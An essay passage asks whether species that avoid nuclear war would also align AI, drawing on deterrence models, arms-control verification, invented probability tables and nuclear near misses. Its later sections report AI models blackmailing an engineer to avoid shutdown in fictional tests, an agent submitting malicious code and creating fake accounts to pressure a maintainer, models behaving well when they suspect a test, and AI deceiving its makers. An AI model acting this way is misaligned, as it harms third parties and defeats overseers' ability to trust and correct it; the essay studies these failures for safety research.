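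### A civilization that stopped its computers

Yudkowsky has imagined a civilization with all of these habits, a parallel Earth called dath ilan that appears in several of his stories. Its Keepers are people whose job is to think about dangerous ideas. A few generations before the main events, the head of the Keepers met secretly with the nine highest legislators and then called a closed assembly of 324 representatives. She told them that the universe was more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that civilization had to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

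She asked the representatives to slow or halt several major technologies and to enforce this with far more surveillance than anyone had considered allowing before. About a fifth of the world's most able people, present and future, would pretend to burn out or retire and then work in secret on a new project. The representatives agreed. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky describes the resulting world as having stopped all progress in its computing industry and making powerful computers only in one hidden base. Most people there have never heard anyone discuss AI as a danger.

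Dath ilan has a single project, with no competitor to race. The project can take as long as it needs, provided nothing else destroys the civilization first. The Keepers also keep dangerous ideas from spreading. Dath ilan acted on an argument, without waiting for an accident.

In the story, dath ilan freezes nearly everyone who dies, in the hope that a later age can revive them. A character explains that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 97% chance that the frozen will be revived. A reader who collected the relevant passages inferred that dath ilan must expect to survive AI. Some readers say that dath ilan also has a 97% chance of solving alignment. That figure comes from the same reader, who reports that Yudkowsky confirmed in private that he thinks dath ilan would succeed in 97% of worlds.

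Other readers objected that the story alone doesn't support that claim. A careful civilization might revive its dead without building AI more capable than itself, so it could reach 97% without solving alignment. The market is also unusual because the Keepers trade in it and know things that other traders don't, so its price may reflect little more than their opinion.

Whatever the right number is, it describes people Yudkowsky invented, so it can't be evidence about real species, though it is evidence about how he sees the problem. He thinks humanity is on course to fail, so if he also thinks dath ilan would almost certainly succeed, he must believe that a species' character can make an enormous difference. But dath ilan differs from Earth in much more than prudence. Its government has long paid intelligent and altruistic people to have more children, and one reader put its median IQ at 143.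 A species could avoid nuclear war without any of this. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Earth "was never going to go down that route", and that at any level of coordination we might plausibly reach, the problem is a technical one.

### Peace that rests on fear

Oesterheld's list of routes to peace included deterrence, which doesn't require the two sides to share any aims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a calculation that suggests deterrence would fail with AI. Take a country that considers a nuclear first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π and brings a victory worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D, and acting has a fixed cost I in either case. If the country waits, peace continues, which counts as zero. Striking pays only if V is greater than

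V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

With a 50% chance of success and a negligible fixed cost, an attacker would need to value victory at more than D, the damage from retaliation. If D doubles, the value of victory must also double to tempt the attacker.

In the AI race described in the same paper, a country that waits can still suffer the disaster, because its rival can cause it. It also can't threaten to retaliate, since the first country to build an AI that serves it would dominate everyone else. The country risks D whether it waits or not, so D cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold for going ahead doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

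Two governments could therefore keep a nuclear peace for a century because each fears the other, and then race to build AI for equally selfish reasons. We could infer nothing from their long peace about how they would behave in the race. This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If each would stop when the other stopped, waiting would lower the risk and D would matter again. Trust or an agreement that both sides could enforce might bring this about.

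*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that fear could restrain AI development after all. A state whose rival was close to building superintelligence would face ruin if the rival lost control of it, and domination if the rival kept control. The threatened state would therefore disable the rival's project first, and fear of such sabotage would make states hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

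In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect such a standoff to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving. They also think it could make misaligned AI more likely. A state that wants to deter its rivals may want AI that strongly favours that state and can be used against them, and AI built to act against large numbers of people could develop a tendency to seek power. They grant that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would speed up military AI development, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might lead them to delegate nuclear launch decisions to machines. A species that had survived because its leaders had time to think could lose that protection during its AI transition.

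### Rules that are hard to check

Even governments that want to keep an agreement need to know whether others are keeping it. States watch each other's weapons with satellites and electronic sensors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that this monitoring relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can independently confirm against objective standards. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers have tried to break neural networks down into parts that humans can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

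How well a species' institutions control a dangerous technology may depend on the technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system and has been notoriously violated, whereas verification is especially well developed for nuclear weapons. In the human record, the only one we have, rules that were easier to check seem to have been easier to keep. A species might therefore look competent mainly because its first deadly weapon was hard to hide.

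AI development leaves some physical traces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to control the supply of advanced computer chips as existing treaties control uranium and plutonium. It cites Baker, who argued in 2023 that verification might become no harder than what inspectors have already managed with nuclear weapons, if they focus on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries being inspected. But most of the methods still need years of research, and better algorithms and training spread across many sites would make inspection harder.

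The traits that avert nuclear war seem to help most with AI when a species starts early, since it can develop ways to inspect chips before it urgently needs them. The fictional civilization dath ilan avoids most of the difficulty of inspection by making all its powerful computers in one place. Luck also matters, because equally competent species would have very different chances of controlling powerful AI if it needed rare and expensive chips on one planet but ran on ordinary machines on another.

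### The first critical try

Nuclear false alarms and accidents were survivable, so governments could learn from them. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky argues that we can also correct mistakes made with weak AI systems, but that once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a serious alignment failure would leave nobody to try again. He calls this the problem of the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it.

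Yudkowsky sees two difficulties here that are easy to confuse. There is a deadline, because computing power and algorithms keep improving until even minor actors can build dangerous AI, and the first critical try has to succeed. He writes that either alone would be a terrific threat to humanity by historical standards.

Prudence can do more about the deadline. If only the most powerful actors hold back, they postpone it. To remove it, a species would have to halt progress in both hardware and software across the whole planet, as dath ilan nearly does. A species that managed this would still have only one critical try. Yudkowsky's claim that human science could solve alignment in a hundred years also assumes unlimited retries.

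Yudkowsky argues that some faults will not appear in the weaker systems that a careful species would test first. For instance, he expects that only a highly capable AI would start behaving well in order to deceive its makers. Researchers could try to produce such faults early and study them. For this to work, they would have to foresee all the dangerous faults and find solutions that still hold in a much more capable system, and he doubts that they can do both.

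Others think progress is gradual enough to learn from. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that AI has advanced through many successive models, in smaller steps than some people feared. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, argues there that "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". If Leike is right, AI offers near misses much as nuclear weapons did, and a species that was good at learning from nuclear near misses should be good at learning from those with AI. The disagreement is about how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Careful testing is worth a great deal if the two are alike, but a careful species might pass every test it had devised and still fail if they differ sharply.

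Yudkowsky also doubts that coordination would be enough. In the 2021 discussion, an anonymous participant asked whether his pessimism was mainly about technical or social difficulties. He said it was technical, and that even a few well-coordinated projects could not stop some other group from building a lethal AI between three months and two years later, because stopping it would require an AI too powerful for them to align in that time. When the participant replied that this sounded like a failure of coordination by humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity coordinated like a telepathic hivemind.

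They may disagree less than it seems. A species has no fixed deadline for solving alignment if everyone can stop, but it has to find a solution quickly if only some can. Either way, delay helps only if the species uses it for productive research. When another participant suggested slowing AI down by making the public afraid of it, Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". Dath ilan uses its delay to put a fifth of its best minds to work on the problem. A species that banned advanced AI for a century and let nobody study it might be no closer to alignment at the end. Nate Soares, another researcher at MIRI, has estimated how often alien species would succeed.

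### Who builds the successor?

The argument so far does not account for differences within a species. The people who build an AI may not be typical of their species, and their character may be what matters. Maxime Riché, in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), calls them the shapers of a spacefaring civilization. They are the smallest group whose traits would give us 80% of the predictive power we would get from knowing everyone's traits. Riché suggests that on Earth they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more widely spread.

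Riché argues that these people emerge from a series of races in which the winners take nearly everything. None of these races directly rewards caution. Countries compete for economic and military power, and the likely winners are those that reward science and enterprise. Companies then compete for money, skilled staff and computing power. Riché expects the advantage to go to firms that were early to sell digital products at scale and that value fast technological progress. Finally, individuals compete for influence over the first superintelligent AIs. Riché guesses that the winners will be extremely able and often from elite backgrounds, and that many will seek power or status.

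Riché also considers catastrophes such as nuclear war, which would tend to remove civilizations with little international cooperation, little empathy for the victims of war or a poor sense of security. But Riché thinks these filters probably have a much weaker effect than the races. Some of the more speculative ones could even work against peaceful species. A society that becomes too peaceful might no longer have to compete, and its culture could then drift in ways that harm its chances of survival.

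If Riché is right, we can infer little about the successor from how peaceful the average citizen is. Suppose each team able to build powerful AI has a 5% chance of being reckless, and one reckless team is enough to spoil the outcome. With ten such teams, the chance that all of them are careful is 60%. With fifty, it falls to 8%, although the typical team is as careful as before. The races could make this worse if reckless teams are faster and so more likely to finish first.

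Riché doesn't estimate how strong the races or the filters are, and says that the essay doesn't review arguments against its main claim. One such argument is that a competent species would intervene in these races. It could license the companies, merge their projects or restrict the supply of chips, which would force the builders to be careful whatever their inclinations. Parts of Riché's own account support this. People can benefit from large shared projects without contributing to them, which favours societies that punish cheating, and the need to delegate work favours norms of honesty and accountability. The countries that win the economic race may therefore be better than most at making and enforcing rules.

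This reply works only if the rules reach the people building AI. In Sotos's model of nuclear danger, only about two leaders had the power to end civilization, so a species could survive a long time because those two were careful or afraid of each other. The same species might never have had to restrain thousands of ambitious engineers and the companies competing to hire them.

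## Could alignment be so hard, or so easy, that prudence hardly matters?

Suppose a species' caution does reach the people who build its AI, and they take their time, test everything and keep to the rules. The third link of the inference, from extra care to alignment, still holds only if aligning AI is neither so hard that they fail anyway nor so easy that careless species succeed too.

### How misaligned AI could undo earlier selection

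Will Aldred described the danger of a very hard alignment problem in a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post in which Jim Buhler argues that the most powerful civilizations will tend to have values that favour expansion. Aldred starts by treating every possible set of values as equally likely, then looks for processes that make some more common. All civilizations, including artificial ones, presumably descend from life that arose on a planet, and natural selection gave that life values that helped it reproduce. Culture then changed those values in ways Aldred finds harder to predict. Later, species whose values lead them into nuclear brinkmanship tend to destroy themselves, and species that want to settle space spread further than the rest.

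Aldred calls the change from biological to artificial intelligence "a potentially important curveball". Because alignment looks difficult, some spacefaring civilizations will presumably be AIs that don't share their makers' values. Aldred expects these AIs' values to vary much more widely than those of species that survived the earlier selection. Misalignment would then probably undo part of that selection's effect.

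Suppose nuclear weapons leave a hundred species alive, 80 of them peaceful, and peaceful species are as likely as the others to lose control of their AI. If ten of the hundred lose control, about 72 peaceful species pass on their values. If 90 lose control, only about eight do. The weapons selected for peacefulness equally strongly in both cases, but in the second case most successors are misaligned, so that selection has little effect on the overall result.

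Aldred doesn't claim that the swamping would be complete. Its extent depends on how many species lose power to their AI, how badly alignment fails, and what the misaligned successors value. After a near miss, a successor might keep most of a peaceful parent's restraint. Aldred also asks how many species would recognize that alignment was practically impossible and decide not to build superintelligence. If many did, prudence would still affect who survives, but living species would stay in charge and there would be no aligned successors.

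### Soares's guess of one in three

Nate Soares thinks that most species solve the alignment problem. In 2022 he described it as "hard but not that hard", and made a wild guess that one third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He also estimated that if humanity somehow never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us and a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would do so. These estimates imply a similar proportion, with misaligned AI responsible for three in eight of the cases in which we are overpowered. He warned that all his numbers were off the cuff.

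Soares admits that he doesn't have much of an argument, but he suspects that a fair number of species are more intelligent than humans, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated by the time they reach our level of technology. Any of these advantages might be enough for a species to get alignment right, which every species has a strong interest in doing. He thinks a species with a hive mind, for example, would probably have an easier time because it wouldn't need to rush.

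Soares thinks humanity first has to aim an AI at one limited task, stopping dangerous AI from spreading, and could then take as long as it needed to learn how to aim AI at anything it liked. A species that coordinated well enough to stop the spread by agreement wouldn't need an AI for that task.

He is much gloomier about humans. In a footnote, he writes that he would be inclined to go lower than one third if the one evolved species we have seen didn't seem "dead-set on destroying itself". Humanity's example makes him more pessimistic about aliens, yet he still expects most of them to do better than us. These views are consistent only if species differ greatly in their ability to align AI.

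For the third link to hold, species must differ in this way, and the more prudent ones must tend to have the advantage. Two of the advantages Soares mentions, intelligence and coherent thinking, don't obviously go with prudence. A brilliant species might be reckless with its weapons and survive by luck. A hive mind might be peaceful internally only because it is a single mind, and be ruthless towards everyone else. We also know humanity's faults in detail and nothing about any other species' faults, so we can easily imagine aliens as more sensible than real ones would be.

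Soares's guess also limits how much prudence could explain. Suppose that 34% of the species that reach the AI transition are prudent, as in the earlier example of survivors after eighty years with nuclear weapons, and that two thirds of all species succeed. Even if every prudent species succeeded, about half of the reckless ones would have to succeed too, and prudent species would have built 51% of the aligned successors. If prudence made no difference, they would have built 34%. The easier alignment is on average, the narrower this range becomes.

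### Three levels of difficulty

We can see the effect of difficulty more fully if we imagine 1,000 species reaching the AI transition, 340 of them prudent and 660 reckless, and give them different chances of success. These chances are invented, as is the 34% share of prudent species.

| Alignment is | Prudent species that succeed | Reckless species that succeed | Share of all successors that are aligned | Share of aligned successors with prudent makers |
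|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% (323) | 90% (594) | 92% | 35% |
| Middling | 70% (238) | 10% (66) | 30% | 78% |
| Hard | 3% (10) | 1% (7) | 2% | 61% |

The last column uses the same form of Bayes's theorem as before, with prior odds of 340 to 660. The ratio of the two chances of success is about 1.06 if alignment is easy, 7 if it is middling and 3 if it is hard.

Prudence might matter little in two different senses. If alignment is easy, prudence barely improves a species' chances, so meeting an aligned successor is almost no evidence about its makers. If alignment is hard, a prudent species is still three times as likely to succeed as a reckless one, so an aligned successor is fairly good evidence of prudent makers. But only 17 of the thousand successors are aligned, and prudent species built about 330 of the 983 misaligned ones. Someone who met an old civilization in that universe would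 almost certainly be meeting a misaligned AI, which is the outcome that worries Aldred.

Easy alignment doesn't support the peaceful picture either. Nearly every successor would keep its makers' values, including the successors of the 594 reckless species that succeeded. Old civilizations would then have roughly the values their makers had when they built AI. If nuclear weapons had not had time to remove most reckless species by then, easy alignment would preserve the remaining mix of cautious and reckless values.

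The top row of the table has to look roughly as it does, because if 90% of reckless species succeed, prudent species can't do much better. Even a perfect record would give them only 36% of the aligned successors. The bottom row has no such limit, because when reckless species have a very small chance of success, prudent species can have a chance many times larger. The factor of three is only an assumption.

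The ratio in the hard case would depend on why alignment was hard. If success required stumbling on one strange idea, prudence might not help, and prudent species' share of aligned successors would stay at 34%. But suppose a species had to get ten separate things right, and prudent species had a 70% chance with each one while reckless species had a 50% chance. About 2.8% of prudent species would succeed at all ten, against 0.1% of reckless ones. Prudent species would then have built 94% of the aligned successors, but only one species in a hundred would have an aligned successor. The third link would be a very strong tendency, but it would do almost nothing to make the universe peaceful.

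For a single species deciding how careful to be, the difference between its chances of building an aligned successor with and without prudence matters more than their ratio. Prudence adds five percentage points if alignment is easy, sixty if it is moderately hard and two if it is very hard. A species that doesn't know how hard the problem is therefore has good reason to be careful, because the problem may be moderately hard, and that is where care helps most.

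### Is the problem equally hard for everyone?

In the table, every species faces the same problem, and some difficulties probably are common to all. Any species that trains a learning system can watch it in only some situations and has to trust it in the rest. Any species that builds something more intelligent than itself has to judge work it can't fully understand. Other difficulties depend on how a species thinks, what it values and how it came to build AI.

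What we should expect to find depends on whether alignment is equally hard for every species. If we consider the three levels of difficulty equally likely, an average of 41% of species succeed. If difficulty is the same everywhere, the true figure is 92%, 30% or 2%, and 41% is only our average over those possibilities. If each species faces its own level of difficulty, about 41% do succeed, and misaligned successors can't make up nearly all successors because some species always have an easy problem.

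But luck would then explain much of the success that the argument attributes to prudence. About three quarters of the aligned successors would come from species that happened to face an easy problem, and only 46% would have prudent makers. If difficulty were the same everywhere, finding a single aligned successor would suggest that alignment is easy at least as much as it would suggest that its makers were prudent. Someone who began with the three levels of difficulty equally likely, and then met an aligned successor chosen at random, should raise the probability that alignment is easy from one third to about 74%.

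Humans may have had some of this luck. In 2019, according to Transformer, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values. The leading approach at the time was trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how such a system might learn human values. Developers then turned to language models, which first learn from vast quantities of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety, says this gave the models a fairly innate understanding of what humans value.

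A species that kept few written records, or never needed to write down what it cared about, might not have had this route. It could be as careful as we are and still face a much harder problem. Secrecy, which could help a prudent species guard its weapon designs, might also leave it with less writing to train on.

What a species has written could also change the effect of its alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models first on invented documents about the character they were supposed to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Two species might likewise use the same method with equal care and get different results because their machines were trained on different writing.

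Some values may be harder to pass on than others. A species that wanted one simple thing could describe it completely, but one whose peace rested on tolerance of many ways of life might have more trouble saying what its successor should protect, and its members might disagree about it. If so, the values that made some species peaceful would also make their alignment problem harder. Nobody has evidence on how common this would be.

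### What current AI systems show

We can directly study how hard alignment is in only one species, our own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid a shutdown. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted a remedy that would also work in situations they had not thought to test.

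They first generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% on three tests covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1%.

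In a very different set of examples, a human user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptations. The advice also worked better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the temptations had not helped. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

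Care seems to help with this problem. A developer in a hurry could train a model on the same dilemmas used in the test, see the score improve and stop there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much like such a model, with a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. To find this out, Anthropic had to keep some tests separate from the training, and to look for the cause of the failure as well as a way to suppress it. But Anthropic ran its own tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers might not get the same results.

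They also suspect that science fiction in the training data had led the models to predict bad behaviour from AI. To counter this, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on new stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A species that had worried about AI for centuries might have written many stories about murderous machines, and would need to offset their effect on the models it trained.

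A more troubling case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

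Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They took a summary of its work up to the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

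With about four such insertions, Mythos 5 would usually answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With sixteen insertions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said attacking would cause harm.

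This result makes training on human writing less reassuring. A model may understand human values well enough to answer a question correctly, then act against that answer partway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

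They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for the other six models were between 0% and 8%. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

Those low rates may overstate the progress, because the later Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's results may mislead in the opposite direction. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better if it believed the consequences were real.

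A prudent species relies on testing more than a reckless one does, so it loses more when tests stop being informative. It can respond by monitoring what happens inside its AI systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has moved towards this kind of monitoring. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

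Lindsey's judgement and the success of the advice experiment are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but that the most obvious training may not. Developers who don't yet know which methods will carry over have to find out by experiment, which takes time.

The failures do not appear everywhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research. All the evidence from the July incident and its replications comes from cybersecurity challenges in which UK AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

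AI could also make patience less important by doing alignment research quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and let them invent and test their own training methods. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. If such agents could handle all of alignment, even an impatient species might get enough research done.

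Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had a public test, so they could use it to check whether a method worked. They contrast these with problems where a person has to judge the result and may miss a mistake. A reckless species could hand over the first kind of problem safely enough. With the second kind, it might accept a wrong solution because it looked right, while a prudent species would at least be more likely to keep checking.

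### From present models to superintelligence

People who know this evidence well still disagree about which row of the table describes humanity's situation. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and he thinks current methods will be enough. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His lower estimate applies even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. If he is right, more alignment research could reduce the risk by at most about eight percentage points, which is close to the easy case.

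Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects effort to make much more difference. He writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the risk from misalignment to 7%. Russell likewise believes that safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards we apply to nuclear reactors. If Greenblatt and Russell are right, alignment is moderately hard, and institutional competence could decide the outcome.

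Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, calls most current language models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He writes that it would be a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of the model Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human, and that he would probably choose Claude. But he remains very worried about later systems, and he told Transformer that the crucial problem is how to oversee AI more intelligent than humans.

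Leike described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models weren't yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects much of what works now to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives one reason the change could be abrupt. When an AI becomes more powerful than people, it can do many more things, including hiding its actions from them, so it may show problems that a weaker system had no opportunity to show.

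Present evidence shows that different training methods give very different results in current AI models, so developers' choices matter. It also shows that a model can score well on one test and still fail elsewhere. It can't show whether any of these methods would control a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues say that this is still an unsolved problem, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

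The trends may be more informative than the scores. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why some more capable models attacked more often. If models behave well only because they can't yet do otherwise, a species that carefully tests its weaker systems will get reassuring results for the wrong reason. Models that hold back because an attack would be harmful give more reason for hope, but before relying on them, their makers need to know whether they would still hold back when they didn't suspect a test.

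We have even less evidence about other species. They would probably also find it hard to trust a trained system in situations they haven't tested, since that difficulty doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans. But they might not have as much writing about their values as we do, or the same mixture of companies, governments and deadlines. Even if humans solved alignment completely, we would know only that it is possible for one species that took one route, and we still wouldn't know how many others found it easy.

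## What does the human record show?

Humanity is the only technological species anyone has observed, so its whole history counts as one case. One case can show that something is possible or refute a claim about every species. It also lets us study how people avoided a disaster, which we can't learn from the fact that they survived. Researchers have studied 13 nuclear near misses, 177 countries in a pandemic and 1,507 volunteers tested on their willingness to take risks, but these are all samples of human behaviour within that one case.

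### Thirteen close calls

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the think tank Chatham House, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states came close to using nuclear weapons, often because of an error or a misread signal.

The first happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with three nuclear torpedoes that its officers could fire without asking Moscow. The United States told the Soviet government it would drop practice depth charges around Cuba, but nobody told the submarines. When charges hit the submarine B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might already have begun. He said he would fire. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

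Three senior officers had to agree before anyone could launch a nuclear torpedo from B-59, while two were enough on the other three submarines. The stricter rule may have helped, but it was luck that the captain who was ready to fire was on the one boat that had it.

The second case shows more planning. On 9 November 1979, the American missile warning system reported a Soviet attack because someone had left a training tape in it. Staff at NORAD, the command responsible for the system, checked a separate network of radars and found no missiles. NORAD then changed its rules on how much evidence a launch would require. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security advisor, heard by telephone that 220 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was a minute away from telling Carter when he learned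 in a third call that no other warning system had detected them.

In September 1983 the Soviet warning system failed. Its satellites signaled that five American missiles were coming while Stanislav Petrov was covering a colleague's shift. His instructions were to report an attack immediately, since his superiors would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike, and the system couldn't detect their trails, so he reported that the alarm was false. Another 15 to 20 minutes passed before he could be sure he was right.

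The two American false alarms ended safely through ordinary prudence: somebody had built a second set of sensors, and people consulted it. Petrov had no such check and had to go against his instructions. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals have prevented disaster several times by breaking the rules. They allow that an officer above Petrov might also have judged the alarm to be false.

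Another case from 1962 shows how much could depend on who received a warning. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had arranged to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls and breathing three times into the receiver during each. The signal came after his arrest. His British contact guessed that the Soviets had extracted the code from him, and told nobody. His American contact passed the warning to his superiors, who made further checks.

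Still, luck can't be the whole explanation, because people in very different positions kept choosing caution. During the Cuban crisis, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, observed that mobilization had sometimes caused war and insisted on keeping military preparations out of sight. In 1973, according to an aide to one of her advisers, the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir refused her defence minister's request to prepare a nuclear demonstration. In 1983, American officials dropped President Reagan from a NATO exercise because they worried how Moscow would interpret his presence. Knowing what nuclear weapons could do seems to have made all of them careful.

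How lucky humanity was depends on how likely each incident was to end in catastrophe, which nobody knows. In the earlier example, a reckless species had a 45% chance of surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons and a prudent one had a 92% chance. Thirteen incidents would produce the first figure if each had a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the second if each had a 0.6% chance. Thirteen escapes in a row would not be very surprising in either case, so we can't infer from them which kind of species we are. A prudent species would presumably have had fewer close calls, so the number we have had is some evidence that we are reckless.

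The list is probably also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues warn that it may include only a small part of the total, and little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea. It also leaves out any incident that would have killed everyone who might have recorded it, a problem called the anthropic shadow.

### What governments did after the scare

The strongest evidence that humanity learned from its close calls is the arms control that followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states eventually promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection, and only nine states have them today. In Sotos's model of how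 civilizations end, this corresponds to limiting the number of people who could start a catastrophe. The two superpowers later capped and then cut their arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

However, nine of the 13 close calls came after the treaty of 1968. The treaties reduced the number of weapons and slowed their spread, but thousands of missiles remained ready to launch, and officers still had only minutes to decide. Lewis and colleagues argue that the famous hotline gives the false impression that rivals can always communicate in a crisis. They also find carelessness at every level. In 1981 the new French president, François Mitterrand, left the launch codes at home in the suit he had worn the day before. In 2007 an American bomber flew between two air bases with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, apparently without its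 crew's knowledge.

Fear of retaliation probably did restrain leaders during the long peace, which many people credit to deterrence. But Lewis and colleagues point out that deterrence isn't the only plausible explanation, and it can't explain why a false alarm didn't start a war. The need to threaten quick retaliation left Petrov's superiors so little time. Even if deterrence was the main cause of the peace, it may not work in an AI race.

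A species can also forget what it learned from a scare. The generation that lived through the Cuban missile crisis negotiated most of the nuclear arms treaties, but some of them have ended under later generations. The United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Messmer et al. (2023) wrote in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* that nuclear risks were rising worldwide, and that nuclear policy had made little use of psychological research on decisions under stress, although health and tax officials had begun to apply it.

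I.e. the learning was real, but sixty years is a short time for it to last if a civilization hopes to survive for thousands.

### Preparation and trust in a pandemic

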